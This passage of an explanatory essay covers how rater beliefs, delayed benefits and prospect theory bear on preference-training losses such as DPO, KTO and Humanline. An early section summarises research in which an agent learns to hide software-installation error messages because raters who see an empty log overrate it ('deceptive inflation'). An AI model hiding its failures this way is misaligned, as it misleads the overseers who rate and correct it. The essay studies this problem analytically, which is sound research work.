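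Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters on a 5-by-5 grid, both of whom wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both raters' choices, but it needed about 15,000 choices, a lot for a grid this small, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that ended in the same place made learning faster. The method also works if raters compare partial returns, since V can then be 0 everywhere. However, the simulated raters followed the assumed formula exactly.

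### Facts the rater cannot see

Raters can also be wrong about what has already happened. Someone judging an AI agent may see a short log but not every command it ran. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that such a rater compares expected total rewards, given what they saw:

P(A over B) = σ(b × (E[G | view of A] − E[G | view of B])),

where G is the true total reward and E is an average over what the rater believes may have happened.

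One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 10, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0. Installing openly is then worth 3 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 2. After a hidden failure, the rater sees an empty log. If they think there is a 10% chance that the log conceals a failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried, they value it at −0.6. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.7 on average, so training favors it over installing openly. This changes only if the rater thinks at least two-thirds of empty logs conceal a failure.

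Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better partly because raters overestimate it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which a policy loses real value in ways that make raters underestimate it less. For instance, if a successful installation normally prints no message, a suspicious rater may assume the agent did nothing. Training can then favor long, detailed logs that the rater would rather not read.

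Suppose raters choose the behavior that looks better to them, and training on their choices produces a policy that looks best but isn't. Compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best, raters must overestimate the trained policy more on average, underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. A policy's apparent reward minus its true reward equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the trained policy because it looks better than the best policy but is worse, and a larger difference requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The result covers DPO as well as methods with a separate reward model.

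Developers who knew exactly what raters believed could include those beliefs in the choice model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the software examples. Standard training never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three versions, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But raters' choices sometimes lack the necessary information. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so no number of choices can reveal whether the rater would value the two cases differently.

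### Ratings given before the benefits arrive

People may rate an assistant before they know how much it helped, even when they can see everything it did. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 people each wrote two workplace briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, one group used an assistant that asked them to specify their goals and break down the task before it wrote a draft, while the other group used an ordinary chat window. Both groups used the ordinary chat window for the second brief.

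An AI judge calibrated on human ratings scored the planning group's first briefs 0.089 points higher on a four-point scale. Human judges, who rated a sample of 107 briefs from both tasks, saw a larger advantage of 0.44 points on the first task. However, the planning group rated their assistant 0.34 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and reported a heavier workload.

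Training an assistant on these helpfulness ratings would probably teach it to skip the planning questions. That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. The planning group spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and some people may reasonably prefer a slightly worse brief that takes much less time. Unlike the quality score, the helpfulness rating reflects the user's effort as well as the result, so a loss that treats the rating as the reward gives weight to both.

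But some benefits came too late to affect the rating. The planning group's second briefs were also better, by 0.070 points, even though both groups now had the same assistant and took about the same time. Three days later, 65% of the planning group could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. The recall result is less certain because only 159 people completed the follow-up. The study was not preregistered, and the AI judge agreed only moderately with human judges.

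*RLHS* (2025) includes later effects by showing evaluators a simulation of what happens after they follow an AI consultant's advice. In simulations of three consulting tasks and in experiments with people, this led to better real outcomes than training on immediate feedback, while users remained highly satisfied. The method partly replaces the rater's forecast with the simulator's, so errors in the simulation can also distort the reward.

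## Loss aversion and reference points in human choice

The regret model measures behavior against the best that was possible. Prospect theory instead measures outcomes against a reference point, which is whatever level a person treats as normal. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles. Most economists at the time assumed that people maximize expected utility, which is the average of the values they place on each level of wealth they might end up with, weighted by the true probabilities.

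Prospect theory combines four ideas that writers often conflate. Reference dependence means people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Loss aversion means a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. Diminishing sensitivity means each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Probability weighting means people usually give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. Someone can have a reference point without being loss averse, and can weight probabilities this way without having a reference point.

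### The value function and the decision weights

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value of a change x from the reference point as

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α for a loss.

The exponent α sets diminishing sensitivity, and λ sets loss aversion. Among the 25 graduate students tested, the median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. With these values, gaining $100 has a value of 57.5, and gaining a second $100 adds only 48.4. Losing $100 has a value of −129.5.

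The theory then multiplies each value by a decision weight instead of a probability. For a gamble with one gain and one loss, the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 13%, and a 95% chance gets 79%. When a gamble has several possible gains, the 1992 version applies the curve to cumulative chances, such as the chance of winning at least $50. The 1979 version applied it to each probability separately, which could rank a gamble above one that was plainly better.

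### One gamble in full

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) give the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. Its expected value is $60, but they note that most people would accept far less than that to give it up.

Suppose the reference point is the money the person has now. The 80% chance of winning gets a weight of 0.607 and the 20% chance of losing gets 0.257. (The two need not add up to 1, because gains and losses have separate curves.) The value of the gamble is then

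0.6074 × 57.54 − 0.2570 × 129.47 = 1.68.

A certain gain of $1.80 has the same value, so the formula predicts that this person would give up the gamble for anything above $1.80. The table shows how much each part of the theory contributes.

| Parts of the theory included | Certain amount worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|
| None (expected value) | $60 |
| Diminishing sensitivity | $56 |
| Loss aversion | $35 |
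| Probability weighting | $35 |
| Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity | $30 |
| All three | $1.80 |

Either loss aversion or probability weighting alone lowers the price to $35. We therefore can't tell from one price whether someone who would sell the gamble for $35 is loss averse, or weighs gains and losses equally but underrates an 80% chance.

The $1.80 is probably too low as a forecast. Tversky and Kahneman's students typically wanted a prize of at least $202 before they would accept a bet with an even chance of losing $100, but the median parameters together predict $274. Each parameter's median can come from a different student, so the medians together may not describe any one student.

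### Evidence for each part

The students made their choices over three one-hour sessions, for a flat fee and with imaginary stakes. One set of questions gives evidence on three of the four ideas. The students considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. When the possible loss grew by $30, to $50, they wanted the prize to rise by $62, to $112, to make up for it. The experimenters then added $70 to every amount, so that nobody could lose. The worse outcome again fell by $30, from $50 to $20, but the students wanted the prize to rise by only $29, from $120 to $149.

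An extra $70 barely changes a person's total wealth, so the drop from $62 to $29 is good evidence of reference dependence. The $62 is about twice the $30, as loss aversion predicts. The $29 is close to $30, which suggests that diminishing sensitivity is slight for gains of this size.

The best evidence for probability weighting comes from choices that the amounts of money cannot explain. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers either a certain $25,000 or a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones stock index. The bet paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. Most of the managers (68%) chose the certain $25,000. A second problem kept the same payments, except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points, and 77% chose the option that could pay $75,000. Under expected utility, removing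 the same payment from both options should not change anyone's choice, but 53% of the managers switched from the $25,000 option to the $75,000 one. Prospect theory explains the switch by giving extra weight to certainty, and the $25,000 was certain only in the first problem.

Diminishing sensitivity has weaker support, partly because probability weighting predicts some of the same behavior. When the chance of a gain was at least 50%, the students avoided risk in 88% of their choices. When the chance of a loss was at least 50%, they took the risk in 87%. Either idea could explain this pattern. For chances of 10% or less, the pattern reversed, and students took risks on gains 78% of the time and avoided them on losses 80% of the time. Diminishing sensitivity predicts the opposite, so the reversal has to come from probability weighting. Individual answers were noisy, with an average correlation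 of only 0.55 between the prices students gave the same gamble in two different sessions.

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated 17 of the questions from the 1979 paper with a much larger sample of 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of 13 comparisons between questions, although the effects were generally smaller than in 1979. The least reliable result was the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when choosing between gains but seek it when choosing between losses. It appeared in 73% of the tests across countries, while the other effects appeared in every country.

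The replication makes the choice patterns behind probability weighting some of the better-established findings in behavioral science, but it doesn't establish loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that when every outcome is a loss, the loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies every value equally and cancels out of the comparison. Measuring λ requires gambles that mix gains with losses, and the 1979 questions included none.

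### How large λ is

Economists still often use a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 in simulations of financial markets, although that estimate comes from 25 students. Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 papers in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The median was 1.69 and the mean 1.97, and about 94% of the estimates were above 1, the value at which losses and gains count equally. In the later published version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), the mean after statistical adjustment is 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102.

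Brown and colleagues describe two other analyses that combine studies and give lower figures. One, of 109 estimates from consumers' choices between brands, gave a λ of 1.49. The other, which refitted a single model to the raw data from 17 articles on gambles, gave 1.31. These differences in λ greatly change the price of the $100 gamble, because its value is a small difference between two large terms. With the other parameters unchanged, a λ of 1.955 raises the price from $1.80 to $7.70, and a λ of 1.31 raises it to about $23. If λ is above 2.36, the person refuses the gamble.

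Some of the variation comes from the definition of λ. If a researcher fits different exponents for gains and losses, λ depends on the unit of money. With exponents of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a λ of 2 for stakes in dollars becomes 1.26 for the same stakes in cents.

Loss aversion also varies widely between people. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) estimated λ for each participant in two experiments and found that 29% of people in one and 24% in the other were gain-seeking, meaning that they gave gains more weight than losses. Many of these estimates are imprecise. In the first experiment, 39% of people were clearly loss averse and 11% clearly gain-seeking, while the other half could not be distinguished from neutral. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also cite research that found gain-seeking behavior in up to 59% of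 the general population, compared with about a quarter of college-age samples. A single λ above 1 therefore describes many people poorly, even if it fits the average.

In 2018 the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that the evidence does not show that losses generally matter more than gains. They attribute some well-known examples to inertia, since a person who keeps an object instead of swapping it may see no reason to act. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart had earlier shown that the measured λ depends on which gambles an experiment offers. People looked loss averse when the possible gains had a wider range than the possible losses. The effect disappeared when the ranges were equal and reversed when the losses had the wider range.

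One explanation is that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have seen recently. If gains run up to $40 and losses up to $20, a gain of $20 and a loss of $10 are both in the middle of their ranges. Someone who treats them as equal will appear to have a λ of 2. Brown and colleagues found that few features of a study's design substantially changed the mean, but averaging many studies cannot remove a bias that most of them share. The evidence supports loss aversion in typical experiments with money much more strongly than it supports treating λ as a fixed trait that people bring to every decision.

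### Where the reference point lies

In Tversky and Kahneman's account, a person first forms a picture of the options, including what counts as a gain, and then values them. Their prospect theory has a formula for how people value the options but no formal account of how they form the picture, so whoever applies the theory has to supply the reference point.

The choice of reference point can matter more than λ. If the person in the $100 gamble already counts on winning, the reference point is $100 above their current wealth. Winning then feels like no change, and losing feels like a loss of $200. The price of the gamble rises from $1.80 to about $57. If the person has already accepted losing $100, winning feels like a gain of $200, losing feels like no change, and the price is about $13.50. In both cases λ has no effect on the price, because the outcomes no longer include both gains and losses.

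Kahneman and Tversky originally proposed that the reference point is the status quo, or what the person has now. In 2006 the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that it is what the person expects. A worker who expected a $1,000 bonus and receives $600 may feel that they have lost $400, although they are $600 richer than before.

An uncertain expectation has several possible outcomes, so the Kőszegi-Rabin model compares each outcome that might happen with each outcome the person might have expected. In the $100 gamble, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of winning when compared with an expected loss, which feels like a gain of $200. There is also a 16% chance of losing when compared with an expected win, which feels like a loss of $200. In the simplest version, these feelings are added to the money itself, and there is no diminishing sensitivity or probability weighting. The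 gamble is then worth

60 + 0.16 × 200 − λ × 0.16 × 200 = 60 − 32 × (λ − 1),

or $20 when λ = 2.25. The λ in this model is not directly comparable with Tversky and Kahneman's, because the money counts once for its own sake and again as a gain or a loss. Losing a dollar from a fixed reference point costs 1 + λ, and gaining one adds 2. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found average λs of 1.65 and 1.49 in their two experiments, so a loss had only about 1.3 and 1.2 times the total weight of an equal gain.

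In the first experiment, 500 people in San Diego chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line. Otherwise they would receive either $20 or nothing, however much they worked. In one condition, the $20 had a probability of 45% and the zero a probability of 5%; in the other, these were reversed. If the reference point is the status quo, the change should not affect effort, because work cannot influence the fixed payment. If people compare their pay with what they expected, a likely $20 makes low earnings feel like a loss, and loss-averse people should work more. People chose to work roughly a quarter more when the $20 was likely, and the increase was larger for those who were more loss-averse (had a higher λ). Gain-seeking people should have worked less, but on average they also worked more.

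The second experiment gave 1,024 people in Bonn one of two objects and let them swap it for the other. Because the objects were handed out at random, about half should have wanted to swap, but only 38% did. Other participants learned that they would have a 50% chance of being forced to swap even if they chose to keep their object. Under the Kőszegi-Rabin model, this risk makes choosing to keep the object less attractive to a loss-averse person, who would half expect each object and feel the loss of whichever one they didn't get. Someone with a λ of 1.5 would have to value their own object 67% more than the other to try to keep it.

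The possibility of a forced swap made people with a high λ more willing to swap and gain-seeking people less willing. These effects canceled out, so the average did not change. Campos-Mercade and colleagues had measured each person's λ beforehand with a different pair of objects, so an ordinary liking for one object cannot explain the pattern. Inertia alone cannot explain it either. This is the best recent evidence that expectations influence the reference point, and it helps explain why earlier researchers, who assumed that everyone was loss averse, got conflicting results. However, the version of the model used in this study does not predict that people will favor the object they were given when no forced swap is possible. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that expectations are probably not the only influence, and mention the status quo as another.

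A recent comparison is a third candidate for the reference point. Walasek and Stewart's results fit this well, since the gambles people had just seen changed how large a gain or loss seemed. The candidates are hard to tell apart in practice because recent experience shapes what people expect.

### Gains and losses between two chatbot answers

A rater who compares two answers neither wins nor loses anything, so a gain or a loss has to mean an answer that is better or worse than some standard. That standard might be the status quo (the answer the rater could have written without help), an expectation (the quality the rater is used to from chatbots), or a recent comparison (the previous answer on the screen). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, interpret DPO as using the rejected answer as the reference point, while their own method assumes that people judge an answer against all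 possible outputs.

If quality is a single number and both answers have the same reference point, loss aversion can change how often raters agree but not which answer is better. Suppose answer A has quality 6, answer B has quality 4, and raters choose by the Boltzmann formula with b = 1, applied to Tversky and Kahneman's value function with the median α and λ.

| Reference point | A | B | Gap in value | Share choosing A |
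|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gain of 3 | Gain of 1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 5 | Gain of 1 | Loss of 1 | 3.25 | 96% |
| 7 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 3 | 3.67 | 98% |

For the same two answers, a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn a reward gap 2.25 times as large from raters who expect excellent answers as from raters who expect poor ones. If expectations rise as chatbots improve, labels collected in different years could imply different gaps for the same pair.

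When answers have several qualities, loss aversion can also change the choice if the rater treats one answer as the standard for both. Suppose A is better by 2 points on accuracy, B is better by 3 points on friendliness, and the rater cares about both qualities equally. To keep the arithmetic simple, let α = 1 and λ = 2.25. If the rater reads A first and treats it as the standard, B offers a gain of 3 and a loss of 2, worth 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, so the rater stays with A. If the rater reads B first and treats it as the standard, A is worth 2 − 6.75 = −4.75, so the rater stays with B. No fixed pair of rewards can account for both choices. But if the rater measures each answer against the other and picks the higher score, B scores −1.5 and A scores −4.75, so the rater picks B, as they would without loss aversion.

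Probability weighting has no obvious role here, because both answers are finished and the rater sees no probabilities. It might matter if raters consider the chance that an answer contains an error they cannot check.

The experiments on λ described above used money, objects and paid work, so they do not show whether people are loss averse when they judge text. Researchers who train language models have borrowed from these experiments instead of measuring raters. Ethayarajh and colleagues quote the median λ of 2.25 but replace λ with two weights that the developer sets. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way that they distort the probabilities of monetary outcomes.

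Researchers could adapt the swapping experiment to measure loss aversion in raters directly. They could present one answer as the current draft and ask raters whether to replace it with another that is better in one respect and worse in another, then reverse the roles of the two answers for a second group. Loss-averse raters would tend to keep whichever answer was the draft. Inertia would have the same effect, so the test would also need a version in which raters must actively choose to keep the draft.

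## Prospect theory in alignment losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues adapted Tversky and Kahneman's value function into a training loss called KTO. They also proved that DPO and another standard method have a related mathematical form, and argued that such losses work partly because they reflect human biases. The proof is sound, but the evidence for this explanation is much weaker.

### Human-aware losses

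In a human-aware loss, the outcome of an answer y is its implied reward,

r(y) = l(y) × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where l(y) is a positive scaling factor. The implied reward is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model. The reference point is the average implied reward over some distribution Q of answers to the same prompt. A value function v, which may never decrease, then gives the answer's value:

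v(r(y) − average of r over Q).

A loss is human-aware if it equals a constant plus the average of this value over the training data, with each example's value multiplied by a nonzero weight. The value function, weights, constant and scaling factor cannot depend on the trained model or the reference model, but Q can.

If the trained model and the reference model are identical, every implied reward is zero, so a human-aware loss must have the same value no matter which model is used for both. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this test to exclude the original form of SLiC. The test also excludes conditional supervised fine-tuning (CSFT), which marks good and bad training answers with different control tokens. Of the four ideas in prospect theory, the definition of a human-aware loss includes only reference dependence, so it does not require loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity.

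To show that DPO qualifies, the proof treats the rejected answer as part of the prompt and puts all of Q's probability on that answer. The reference point is then the rejected answer's implied reward. With l = β, v = ln σ and a weight of −1, the formula equals the DPO loss.

The theorem also covers PPO-Clip, the usual form of proximal policy optimization, which was long the default reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. PPO-Clip works on single tokens and limits how much changing a token's probability in one update can improve the loss. The average log-ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old model's is at least zero over the new model's tokens and at most zero over the old model's. The average is therefore exactly zero over some mixture of the two models, which the proof uses as Q. The proof is valid but gives no reason to think that a rater judges tokens against such a mixture.

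DPO's value function looks loss averse because it bends downward everywhere, and any increasing curve with that shape falls more for a step down than it rises for an equal step up, wherever the step starts. Moving from 0 to −1 lowers ln σ by 0.62, while moving from 0 to 1 raises it by 0.38, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio changes with distance, from 1.05 at a distance of 0.1 to 2.5 at a distance of 2. In Tversky and Kahneman's function the ratio is λ at every distance, because the slope changes abruptly at the reference point. The bend in DPO's curve comes from taking the logarithm of a Bradley-Terry probability, which can be derived from random noise without any reference to gains or losses.

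### Deriving KTO

KTO's labels mark each answer as desirable (a thumbs-up) or undesirable (a thumbs-down). Developers with preference pairs can split them, labeling each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this assumption naive, since both answers in a pair may be good.

The outcome is the log-ratio, r = ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The reference point, z₀, is the average log-ratio over all the answers the trained model could give, which is the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model.

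Tversky and Kahneman's power function makes training numerically unstable, so KTO replaces it with the logistic curve, which also flattens in both directions away from the reference point. The setting β controls how quickly it flattens. Finally, two weights replace λ: λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones. The loss for one answer is

λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if it is desirable, and

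λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) if it is undesirable.

Suppose β = 0.1, both weights are 1, and z₀ = 1. If training has made an answer 20 times as probable, r is 3.0 and σ(0.2) is 0.55. The loss is 0.45 if the answer has a thumbs-up and 0.55 if it has a thumbs-down. Training raises the answer's log-probability for a thumbs-up and lowers it for a thumbs-down, and the gradient with respect to that log-probability has a magnitude of 0.025 in both cases.

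The reference point, z₀, is meant to discourage crude changes to the model. If the model makes a desirable answer more probable by moving far from the reference model in general, z₀ also rises and the loss barely improves. To lower the loss further, the model has to learn what sets the desirable answer apart.

Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling many new answers, which is slow. KTO instead pairs prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, such as a tax question with a recipe, and averages their log-ratios. If the average is negative, it uses zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased but argue that a person's reference point would be biased too, toward answers they had rated recently.

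| Loss | Reference point | Value curve |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Implied reward of the rejected answer | ln σ, which bends downward everywhere |
| PPO-Clip | Zero, by construction | Probability ratio, flat beyond the clipping limit |
| KTO | KL divergence from the reference model | σ, which flattens in both directions |

DPO's reference point at least involves an answer that the rater saw. KTO's reference point, z₀, is computed from the model and moves during training. It starts at zero, when the trained model and the reference model are identical, and usually rises as they diverge. An answer with a log-ratio of 3 counts as a gain of 3 when z₀ = 0 but as a loss of 2 when z₀ = 5, even though the rater's thumbs-up was recorded before training and stays the same.

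### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared two human-aware losses, DPO and a simplified offline PPO, with two that are not human-aware, SLiC and CSFT. They trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. Two losses of each kind are too few to show that being human-aware improves results, because the losses also differ in other ways.

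The simplified PPO used a reward of +1 for each preferred output and −1 for each rejected one, instead of a learned reward. It still performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest. This result suggested that thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels might be enough.

KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. When both followed supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, they were competitive at every size. Without that stage, KTO was significantly better on the 7-billion and 30-billion Llama models, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the smaller Pythia models. KTO still beat DPO on the 7-billion Llama model after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers and raised λ_D to compensate.

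People also chose KTO's answers over the data set's own answers more often than they chose DPO's (72.9% versus 62.1%, with 214 comparisons for each method). With GPT-4 as judge, the gap was smaller (65.2% versus 60.0%) and not statistically significant.

In the ablations, the researchers changed one part of KTO at a time and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI judge, so any advantage here cannot depend directly on a human rater's biases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

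| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with ln σ as the value curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line as the value curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| KTO with λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
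| KTO with λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The moving reference point added about four points to KTO's scores on both GSM8K and BBH. The shape of the curve mattered more, since replacing σ with ln σ, the curve in DPO, removed most of KTO's advantage over DPO on GSM8K and all of it on BBH.

### What the weights show

Default KTO has no loss aversion, because it weights desirable and undesirable answers equally and its logistic curve is symmetric for gains and losses of equal size. Lowering the weight on desirable answers (λ_D) to 0.5 while keeping the weight on undesirable answers (λ_U) at 1 doubles the relative weight of losses, which is close to Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25. That change cut the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5, though it should have helped if KTO worked by matching human loss aversion.

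Doubling the weight of gains also lowered both scores, so these results support equal weights. The effect of extra weight on losses varied by task. On HumanEval, a programming test, setting λ_D to 0.5 raised the score slightly, from 30.9 to 32.2.

From their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5,

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. The rule first corrects for the imbalance in the data and then gives gains at least as much weight as losses. They suggest that this works because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that the opposite may be better for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

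The weights also differ from λ in what they apply to. In prospect theory, λ applies to any outcome below the reference point, whereas in KTO, λ_D applies to every answer with a thumbs-up, including one whose log-ratio is currently below z₀. The two would match only if training ended with every thumbs-up answer above the reference point and every thumbs-down answer below it.

### When DPO favors the minority answer

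One theoretical argument for KTO concerns raters who disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to B, and the rest prefer B. At DPO's optimum,

π(A)/π(B) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) × π_ref(A)/π_ref(B).

With a 60/40 split and β = 0.1, the first factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the reference model's odds for B exceed about 58 to 1, the trained model will still be more likely to produce B, the minority's choice. For example, reference odds of 100 to 1 become 1.7 to 1. With β = 0.5, the reference odds only need to exceed 2.25 to 1 for B to remain more likely.

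In these cases, DPO's implied reward is still higher for A, consistent with the raters' preferences. The result comes from the KL penalty, and RLHF with a perfectly accurate Bradley-Terry reward model would have the same optimum.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update with equal weights always raises the odds of the majority's answer, A, over the minority's answer, B. The proof assumes that A and B are the only possible answers and holds the reference point fixed during the update. But under those assumptions, the loss keeps falling until A has all the probability, whether 60% or 99% of raters prefer it. KTO avoids the minority answer by ignoring the size of the majority, much as the hinge loss does. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

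The guarantee also fails if losses get more weight than gains. By the same equations, with a 60/40 split, λ_D = 0.5 and λ_U = 1, the first KTO update moves toward B whenever the reference model gives B more than four times the probability of A. In this example, loss aversion makes KTO more likely than DPO to move in the wrong direction.

### Humanline and probability weighting

KTO omits probability weighting because people do not see the probabilities of a model's outputs. *Humanline* (Liu et al., 2025) restores it to explain why online training, in which the model learns from answers it has just written, usually works better than offline training on a fixed data set. The paper proposes that people have a distorted impression of what a model is likely to write, and that training should use answers in proportion to those distorted probabilities. New answers from the current model should match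 these proportions more closely than old answers from another model. The paper illustrates the idea with hypothetical curves and does not measure anyone's impressions.

The derivation begins with the weighting formula w(p) from prospect theory. A whole answer has a tiny probability p, and for tiny probabilities the formula is close to p^γ. Because p is the product of the token probabilities, the distortion can apply to each token separately. Liu and colleagues simulate it by rejecting a token when

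π(token)/π_ref(token) < M × B,

where M is an upper bound on the ratio and B is a random number from a Beta distribution with parameters γ and 1. They then generalize the rule by adding a second limit for tokens whose ratio is too high and letting both Beta parameters vary.

Clipping is a special case of this rule. PPO clips the ratio to a fixed range such as 0.8 to 1.2, as does GRPO, a simpler relative that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. If both Beta parameters grow without limit while their proportion stays fixed, B stops being random and the rejection rule becomes a fixed range. Liu and colleagues conclude that clipping, which engineers introduced to stabilize training, reproduces a human perceptual bias.

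The proof does not fully support the conclusion. For most people γ is between 0 and 1, but the proof sends the corresponding parameter to infinity, which removes the part of the rule that came from human data. A fixed cutoff can belong to the same family of rules as a human curve without being a human bias. The derivation also applies the curve to probabilities far smaller than those in any gamble. For example, if each token in a 100-token answer had a 50% chance, the whole answer would have a probability of about one in 10³⁰.

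The practical method has two parts. Humanline syncing regularly replaces the reference model with the trained model from the previous step. Humanline clipping limits every token's ratio to between about 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers to a stronger model's, after adjusting for length.

| Loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
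|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

Humanline closed nearly all of the gap between offline and online training, and the GRPO version trained more than six times faster than online GRPO. But the result depends on where the offline answers come from. With a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Humanline DPO matched online DPO when the answers came from a smaller Gemma 2 model. With answers from Llama 3, it reached only 56.3%, compared with 66.5% for online DPO.

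Most of the improvement came from syncing, which changes the standard of comparison and does not use the probability curve. Clipping was still needed to close the gap. When Liu and colleagues replaced clipping with random rejection, which is closer to the psychological theory, performance was no better and training was less stable.

Humanline also worked on math problems, where a program checks the answers. A small model trained with Humanline GRPO got 59.3% of the test problems right, the same as with online GRPO, even though it generated new training answers 64 times less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the model reasons in human language. But no rater's perception affects whether an answer is correct, so the result is at least as good evidence for an ordinary training benefit as for an effect of human perception.

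Liu and colleagues assume that distortions found with money carry over to model outputs, and they list this as a limitation. They make the assumption because measuring people's impressions of so many possible outputs would be intractable.

### Whether these losses describe a rater

Mirroring human biases can explain why these loss functions work only if the functions contain those biases, and they contain only some of them. KTO has a reference point and diminishing sensitivity, but its default version lacks loss aversion. DPO has a reference point, but its curve gets steeper as losses grow, which is the opposite of diminishing sensitivity.

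Applying prospect theory to alignment losses also assumes that raters have these biases when they judge text. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They write that the value function for gambles almost certainly differs from how people perceive the quality of text, and they leave finding a better value function to future work.

A more basic problem is that the terms in the loss may not correspond to anything a rater perceives. In prospect theory the outcome is the money a person gains or loses, whereas in KTO it is a change in log-probability, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 20 in a million, the outcome is 3.0 nats, but the rater sees the same text.

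The best defense of this substitution is the formula behind DPO, which uses the log-ratio in place of the reward but holds only at the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. KTO does not optimize that objective, so its log-ratios need not match rewards even after training. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so KTO assigns the same outcome to a brilliant answer and a terrible one.

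It is also unclear how a loss should handle a human bias. A choice model would use the bias to infer the reward behind a biased choice. KTO accepts each label without correcting for bias and maximizes a value function. It does not specify the probability that a rater gives a thumbs-up, so no pattern of ratings could contradict it.

The ablation with ln σ is closer to a choice model. If raters give a thumbs-up with probability σ(β(r − z₀)), maximum likelihood leads to exactly that version of the loss. Default KTO has no such clear account of how raters assign labels, but it scored 11.0 points higher than the ablation on GSM8K and 9.4 points higher on BBH.

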